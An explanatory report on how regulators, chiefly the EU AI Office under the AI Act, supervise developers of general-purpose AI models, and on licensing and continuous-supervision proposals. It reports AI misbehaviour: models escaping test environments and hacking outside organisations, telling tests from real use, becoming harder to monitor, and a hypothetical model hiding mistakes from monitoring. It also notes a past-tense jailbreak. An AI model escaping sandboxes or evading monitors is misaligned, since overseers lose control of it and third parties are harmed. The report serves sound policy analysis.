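# Supervising general-purpose AI models: the problems regulators face and the options proposed

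## What supervising a general-purpose AI model involves

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are the main example. A handful of companies develop the most capable models, and people in almost every sector use them. Governments have not settled who should oversee those companies, or with what powers.

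A supervisory authority is a public body with the legal power to monitor regulated companies, demand information from them and act on what it finds. Its work has six steps. It sets rules or interprets those set by a legislature, identifies the companies and products they cover, gathers information from the companies, tests products when documents do not settle the matter, demands changes, and punishes companies that break the rules. The EU's AI Act provides for all six, but the powers to demand, test and fine have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission notice.

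General-purpose AI models reach many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI said in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, that it alone had 1.2 billion. Companies also replace their models quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, describes the model's abilities and test results and is dated 7 April. By 25 June, Anthropic (2026) was already correcting the card for a newer model.

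### Models, systems and the firms behind them

Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at producing text, images or other data. To make the model useful to most people, someone has to add other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access. The result is an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with such components.

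The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under Article 3, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A downstream provider builds a system around a model, often someone else's. A deployer uses a system in its own work, such as a hospital that buys an assistant to write up patient notes. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

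Developers also choose how to release a model. They can keep the weights closed and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API), or they can release open weights, which lets anyone download the model, alter it and run it elsewhere.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Product rules usually start from what a product is for. Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system states its "intended purpose" in the instructions and sales materials, and an inspector can check the system against that statement. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. Article 3 defines it by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks, which gives an inspector little to measure.

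Lawmakers therefore turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number in advance, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate either language or, from text, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

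The lower figure is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters (in practice, weights) on a large amount of data, according to the law firm BCLP in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23, operations. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the same text, takes about 10^25.

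These thresholds create presumptions that can be rebutted. A model that passes 10^23 but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 may try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate other models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The Commission can also amend the criteria as the technology develops, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

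Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now gain a good deal of capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not capture. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also transfers skill cheaply. The European Commission's guidelines cover part of this problem. A smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This rule helps when the authority knows which model the variant came from.

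### From the training run to internal use

The authority first has to learn that a company is planning a large training run. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. PPC Land notes that companies reserve computing power well ahead, so the duty applies while the run is still being planned. This could give the authority weeks or months of warning, but it relies on the company to report itself. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported, if it learns of the model some other way.

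Developers often use a finished model internally before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the date on the system card. Regulators can learn about a released model from its customers, price and public complaints, but they get no such signals from an internal one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting deadlock, in which an authority needs facts such as the training compute to establish jurisdiction over a model but cannot compel the company to supply them until it has done so. Models that never reach the public may still fall under the EU's AI Act, according to Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

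Once the Commission knows of the model, Article 91 lets it request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Knowing what to ask for is the hard part, because the company knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, while an official may not know that a given test took place.

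Outsiders can give regulators only limited help in supervising these models. Firms that build on a model can report its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but the public sees little of how these models work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that supervision and enforcement therefore fall almost entirely on the AI Office and the market surveillance authorities.

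### Testing the model

A developer's documents describe a model as the developer sees it, so an authority will sometimes want to run its own tests. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so. Nobody can write a checklist for these evaluations like the list of parts a vehicle inspector works through, because people may ask a model anything. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and they report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

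Claude Mythos Preview shows how a short test can miss problems. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before letting the model work more widely inside the company as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic calls the final model greatly improved. Still, Anthropic's review missed the problem even though the company had full access to the model and the expertise of the people who built it, and an outside authority would start with less of both.

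In many countries, supervision would also start later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where the state itself assesses models, it does so after release and without imposing any duty on the developer.

### Release, and a product from another firm

If a test reveals a serious danger, the authority will want the model changed or taken off the market. Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

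Such a request can work when a model's weights are closed, because the provider controls access. In 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks those safeguards. An authority that tested only Fable 5 would have learned little about the dangers of Mythos 5. When the weights are open, the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards more easily.

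They can also turn the model into a product. Cursor, a coding software company, took the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained them further on code, and launched the result as Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* recounts that the launch post did not name Kimi and that a co-founder later called the omission "a miss". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported the confirmation that Composer 2 was based on Kimi two days after the launch. A regulator who had read only the launch post would not have known that Cursor had built on Moonshot's model.

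Under the EU rules, a firm that significantly modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider of such a model itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's model Kimi. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor therefore used about three times the original compute, or about nine times the threshold, and on that measure it would be a model provider. Moonshot might still have duties for Kimi. If Cursor had trained the model only lightly, Moonshot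 alone would have kept the duties for the model.

Punishment raises the same problem. EU fines go up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but regulators must first establish who is responsible. A harmful output may result from the original training, a later modification, the software around the model or the user's actions. The AI Act is also less specific about models than about systems. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, it expressly requires the authorities to respond, for instance with a recall. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it leaves comparable action on models with systemic risk to the Commission's discretion.

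### The challenges in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties that policymakers face into four groups.

**Gaps in scientific understanding.** Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, or guarantee that it will avoid a given harm. In one study the report cites, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores still stayed close to those of more reliable models.

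**Information asymmetries.** Companies usually say little about their training data. An authority that cannot see the data will struggle to tell whether the developer filtered it, a precaution that can keep a model from learning about biological threats.

**Market failures.** A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Much of the harm from AI systems also falls on people other than the developer. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts.

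Major laws take years to draft and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month. Applications in healthcare, finance and education also rely on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect all three sectors at once.

Weak science and missing information leave policymakers with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". A rule made early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but damage may occur while they wait for firm evidence. The report takes no position on policy.

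### Who should supervise

People who accept that whole list still disagree about who should do the work. There are five main views:

- A central public authority should supervise the models, as the AI Office does in the EU.
- The state should license each developer and supervise it continuously.
- Existing regulators and prosecutors should apply the powers they have, without a new AI authority.
- Private auditors should examine the developers, and a public body should oversee the auditors.
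- Developers should enter voluntary agreements with governments, and government institutes should test the models without regulating them.

Supporters of the proposed options disagree about whether public authorities can hire enough experts and find out what developers know, and whether supervision can keep pace with new releases. They also disagree about which authority has jurisdiction over a model that one company trains, another modifies and a third uses, and whether supervisors and auditors can stay independent of the companies they examine.

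## A central public authority for the models: the EU AI Office

The companies that develop the most capable models sell the same ones in all 27 EU countries. If each country supervised those companies separately, it would need its own specialists in machine learning, computer security and biology, and 27 teams would test the same few models. The main argument for a central supervisor, such as the EU's AI Office, is that it can gather the specialists in one team and test each model once.

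Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By contrast, national authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that dividing this work among 27 authorities has slowed enforcement, and that some of them have been criticized for thin resources and inconsistent decisions.

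Supporters of this arrangement also want the duties to fall on the company that knows the model best. A hospital that buys an assistant for patient notes can check the notes for accuracy, but it cannot find out what text the model learned from or whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. The provider can find out both, and its corrections to the model can reach every product that runs on it.

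A single authority also helps companies, because a provider can prepare one set of documents for it. With 27 authorities, one might demand a test that another considered pointless, and the added cost would be hardest on smaller providers. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so a US developer cannot avoid the rules by staying in the US, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini points out in The Next Web.

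The drawback is that enforcement depends on one office. Under the GDPR, a slow authority delays the cases it leads. If the AI Office lacks staff or hesitates to act, no national authority can enforce the model rules in its place.

### What providers must do

Article 53 places four duties on companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market:

- to keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request
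- to give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the documentation or inform the firms that build on the model, unless it poses systemic risk.

The public summary is meant to help people such as publishers and photographers find out whether a model may have learned from their work. Providers are to list their main data collections in a template drawn up by the Commission, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Many companies were slow to comply. Early in 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported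 that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, had filled in the template in detail, while the leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions.

Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure that houses it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

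These duties are broad. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how small a risk must be before a company may release the model.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies some of that detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does.

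Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The Commission's guidelines offer more trust to providers that sign the code of practice, Christoph explains, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signing can also affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments a provider has made under a code. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties as Google, which did, but should expect to spend more time proving that it meets them.

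Commitment 8 of the Code, for example, covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how risk is handled, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance about it. The provider must also ensure that the people who hold these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture".

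An official can quickly check whether a company has assigned the four responsibilities, but judging its risk culture is much harder. Yet the Commission's report, published almost three months after enforcement began, identifies the assignment of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

### The Scientific Panel

The AI Office also gets help from the Scientific Panel, which consists of up to 60 independent experts serving renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. At least 80% of the experts must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, and most work at universities.

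Besides giving advice, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. An alert is one of the grounds on which the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of a model. This lets people outside the Commission prompt an investigation of a danger that officials have missed or been slow to act on.

Providers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel to monitor models in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year-long gap.

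The panel has since become busier. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says the panel's members warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

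### From a request to a recall

The Commission's powers over a provider increase in steps. It will usually begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the provider does not reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the provider then risks a fine for failing to answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

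Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not sufficient or when the Scientific Panel has sent an alert. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards. Officials can then design tests to cover the gaps instead of repeating the company's.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows why the power to demand access matters. The EU asked Anthropic for access to Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reports. Until then, the Commission could only ask. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A provider that refuses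 access can now be fined for the refusal alone.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can request corrective measures under Article 93, up to a recall in the most serious cases. Here too it may start with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer a settlement.

Suppose the AI Office finds that a model too readily helps users break into computer networks. The provider might offer to monitor suspicious accounts and limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to vetted customers. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make those promises legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct.

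Such a settlement could bring in safeguards within weeks, while a disputed case might take years and outlast the model. But the Commission never rules on whether the provider broke the law, so other providers learn what one company agreed to do without learning what the Act required of it.

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text of the Act as it stood in July 2026, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit applies. The cap is the same whether the company has broken a substantive rule, ignored the Commission's request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93.

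Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling on fines, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or deny access. According to the table of fines in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, that ceiling belongs to Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify some high-risk systems.

The mistake matters because a lower ceiling for withholding information would give companies a reason to hide breaches. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover is more than €9 billion. If a company of that size had skipped safety tests that the Act requires, and the AI Office asked for the results, a 1% ceiling would mean that it risked a fine of about €3 billion for refusing to answer and three times as much for admitting the breach. Article 101 removes this incentive by setting the same maximum fine for withholding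 the information as for the breach itself.

Before imposing these fines, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission must also weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

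### The first requests for information

The AI Office began by sending requests under Article 91. Press reports differ on when it sent the first ones, but statements from the Commission resolve most of the discrepancy. In an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August 2026, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* gives the date as 1 September, but that is when the Commission told reporters about requests it had already sent.

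The requests covered two subjects, each with a different number of recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions had gone to some developers of "the most advanced" models. She said that not every provider had received them because the Commission had already been in close contact with several in the preceding months.

The Commission sent the questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, it wrote to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

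Probably only some of these companies had to answer questions about safety, although some reports give the impression that all of them did. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. The spokesman was most likely counting the recipients of both sets of questions together. Mätzler supports this reading, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

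In its security questions, the Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI model, from stealing a model's weights. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

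The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thinks it demands more than the title suggests. In his reading, the AI Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk. It also expects them to have written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. He writes that the AI Office's approach had been very cooperative before August.

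### Dialogue before compulsion

The European Commission still prefers cooperation and describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice". In these meetings, officials and providers discuss how a company assesses and reduces risk. Before August, the Commission announced that it would continue and perhaps intensify the talks, and that it might use its formal powers where the talks were not enough.

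There are good reasons for voluntary dialogue with companies. An engineer can often explain in an afternoon what a legal department would take weeks to put in writing, and officials who do not yet know which tests exist can ask as they go along. Talks also suit an office with few staff. But the company chooses what to show, and officials may not notice what it leaves out.

Researchers and civil-society groups worried that the Commission would be too patient. Soares reports that they sent it a letter shortly before its powers took effect, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and to act before a major incident forced it to.

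A second letter, sent in November, called on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Providers report how much computing power they used and how their models did in tests, and the AI Office needs some way to check both. A request for information produces more statements from the same company, so on this point the critics are right that requests alone cannot enforce the law. Article 92 provides the power to check a company's test results.

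Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access would be enough either. Providers still decide largely for themselves what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Office could verify every number in a company's report and still not know why the company considered those numbers good enough. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Providers would have to disclose their decisions, but the authority would not make the decisions for them. This would make companies easier to compare, though a provider could keep low standards as long as it disclosed them.

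Christoph is more hopeful about early steps short of a fine, citing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph writes that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He does not measure that change. He also notes that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

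Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are the first test of how far the Commission will use its powers over the models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

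The two companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and turned to formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites the Euronews report. Uuk writes that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

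Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing.

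## Licences and continuous supervision of each developer

Under the AI Act, most of a provider's duties apply to a particular model and depend on how much compute went into it or whether the company has put it on the market. Some researchers and lawmakers instead want officials to monitor the company itself throughout the year, including work it never sells. Some also want developers to get permission before they train or release their most capable models.

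### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for supervising the companies that develop frontier AI, a common name for the most capable models at any given time. He defines supervision as a combination of two powers that bank supervisors already have. Officials can obtain private information without opening a formal investigation, for instance by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They can also decide for themselves how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product.

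A supervisor's discretion is useful when nobody can write good rules in advance. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether each model can help someone make a biological weapon, and an official learns in a meeting that a new model has begun to hide its mistakes from the company's monitoring software. The testing requirement doesn't cover that. A supervisor could ask for the monitoring logs the same day, but an authority that can only enforce the law as written would have to wait for the legislature to amend it.

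Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly read regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results, and pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where many of the worst dangers are still speculative, because the government can learn about the technology before imposing strict rules.

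In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials wide discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. He argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. The last is the hardest to establish, since no country has yet supervised AI developers in this way for long enough to show results.

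### Covering companies instead of models

Wills's example of a compute threshold has the same weakness as the EU's thresholds, because developers can improve a model without using much more training compute. To avoid this, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law apply to large AI developers because of their size, whatever models they make.

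The California bill SB 1047 illustrates the problem with thresholds based on training compute. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

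Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, and a legislature would have to decide whether the compute used to write that text counts. It would also have to decide how to count training runs that fail and start again, and models that keep learning after release. Officials could settle these questions, but developers would then have a reason to keep their training just below the threshold, and officials would have to audit their calculations.

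Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that rules on individual models would miss. A developer might fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a valuable training method. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent without information on how to make pathogens and the other is a weak model with that information.

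Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the supervision of AI developers with how US law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a company does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank manages itself badly, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. They think AI developers are more like banks, since users and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release.

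One sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators without technical training to understand. The proposal leaves open what the covered companies would have to do, so the same threshold could trigger anything from a few public reports to full supervision.

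The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, combines the two approaches. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. That spending averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

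A $1 billion spending threshold would miss a small company that gets a capable model for far less, through distillation or by altering open weights. The compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act would catch some small companies, but probably not one that relied on distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a role, though a smaller one.

### Lessons from banks and nuclear plants

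A more intensive form of supervision would assign each developer a permanent team that receives a steady flow of information. Supporters call this dedicated continuous supervision and borrow the idea from two industries.

The largest US banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people working only on each of the eight largest banking groups. The teams spent most of their time reading the reports and meeting managers. They mainly checked how the bank managed risk, and left individual decisions to the bank. A team member might ask a manager how he became comfortable with a large loan, and examine the underlying data if the answer was poor.

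The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Supporters of continuous supervision don't think AI requires this. A nuclear inspector needs to see the equipment, but most of the evidence about a bank or an AI developer is on computers. Britain's bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The main exception for AI would be examining a model's weights, which officials should do on the company's premises to avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

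A supervisor would want to see the evidence that an AI developer's own safety staff rely on. This includes the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, records of its outputs with customers' names removed, and versions of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If a safety test gave a surprisingly good result, the supervisor could try to repeat it.

The main reason to supervise developers all year is that dangers can arise at any time, not just at a release. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most worrying behaviour appeared during internal use, after Anthropic's 24-hour review and before the release. An official who checked the model only at release would have learned of this behaviour late, and only if Anthropic chose to mention it.

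Continuous supervision is expensive, but few companies would need it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States. Supervising them all with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take between 75 and 200 people.

Banking and nuclear power have accepted measures of risk. A nuclear inspector can ask how likely a reactor's core is to be damaged in a given year, and a bank examiner can ask how much the bank might lose on a bad day. But researchers have no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Supporters reasonably say this makes flexible supervision more suitable than fixed rules, but it also makes a supervisor's judgement harder to check. If a supervisory team tells a company to delay a model and the company disagrees, neither side has an accepted measure to support its case.

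### Evidence that supervision works

The effect of bank supervision is hard to measure because supervisors pay the most attention to banks that are large or in trouble. A simple comparison of closely supervised banks with others could therefore make supervision look harmful even if it helped.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and records of supervisors' working hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention. A bank of a given size may be among the largest in one district but not in another. The economists matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, so that the main difference between them was how closely supervisors watched them.

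The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and industry downturns hurt them less. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

This is good evidence against the idea that close supervision must hold companies back, but weaker evidence on whether supervision would make AI safer. All the banks in the study were already supervised, so the researchers measured the effect of more attention, not of introducing supervision. The most important difference from AI is that bank examiners know what a bad loan looks like. The researchers also had years of data on loan losses, which are common, whereas disasters caused by AI would be rare. With only five to ten developers, nobody could assemble a similar set of matched pairs.

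Bank supervision has also failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that officials had examined each bank closely but overlooked the dangers arising from connections between banks. Supervisors responded by running stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope if others got into trouble, and by examining the same question at several banks at once. AI supervisors might need similar methods if agents from different companies begin to work together on a large scale.

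### Permission before release

A supervisor usually lets a company go ahead and intervenes when something looks wrong, but under a licensing system the company has to wait for approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential early proposal, sets out the licensing option. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Their case rests on three features of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, so a regulator who waits for a model's release may act too late. The authors wanted public standards for developers and a duty to report to the government. To enforce the standards, they suggested either giving an authority the power to punish breaches or requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and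 potentially to develop one. They did not choose between the two, and warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

OpenAI openly supported licensing that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the US government later turned against regulation and tried to stop the states from passing their own AI laws. A few members of Congress continued to pursue the idea. In 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* says the office would have had 50 technical experts to check advanced models for safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from releasing an advanced model unless they complied with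 a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

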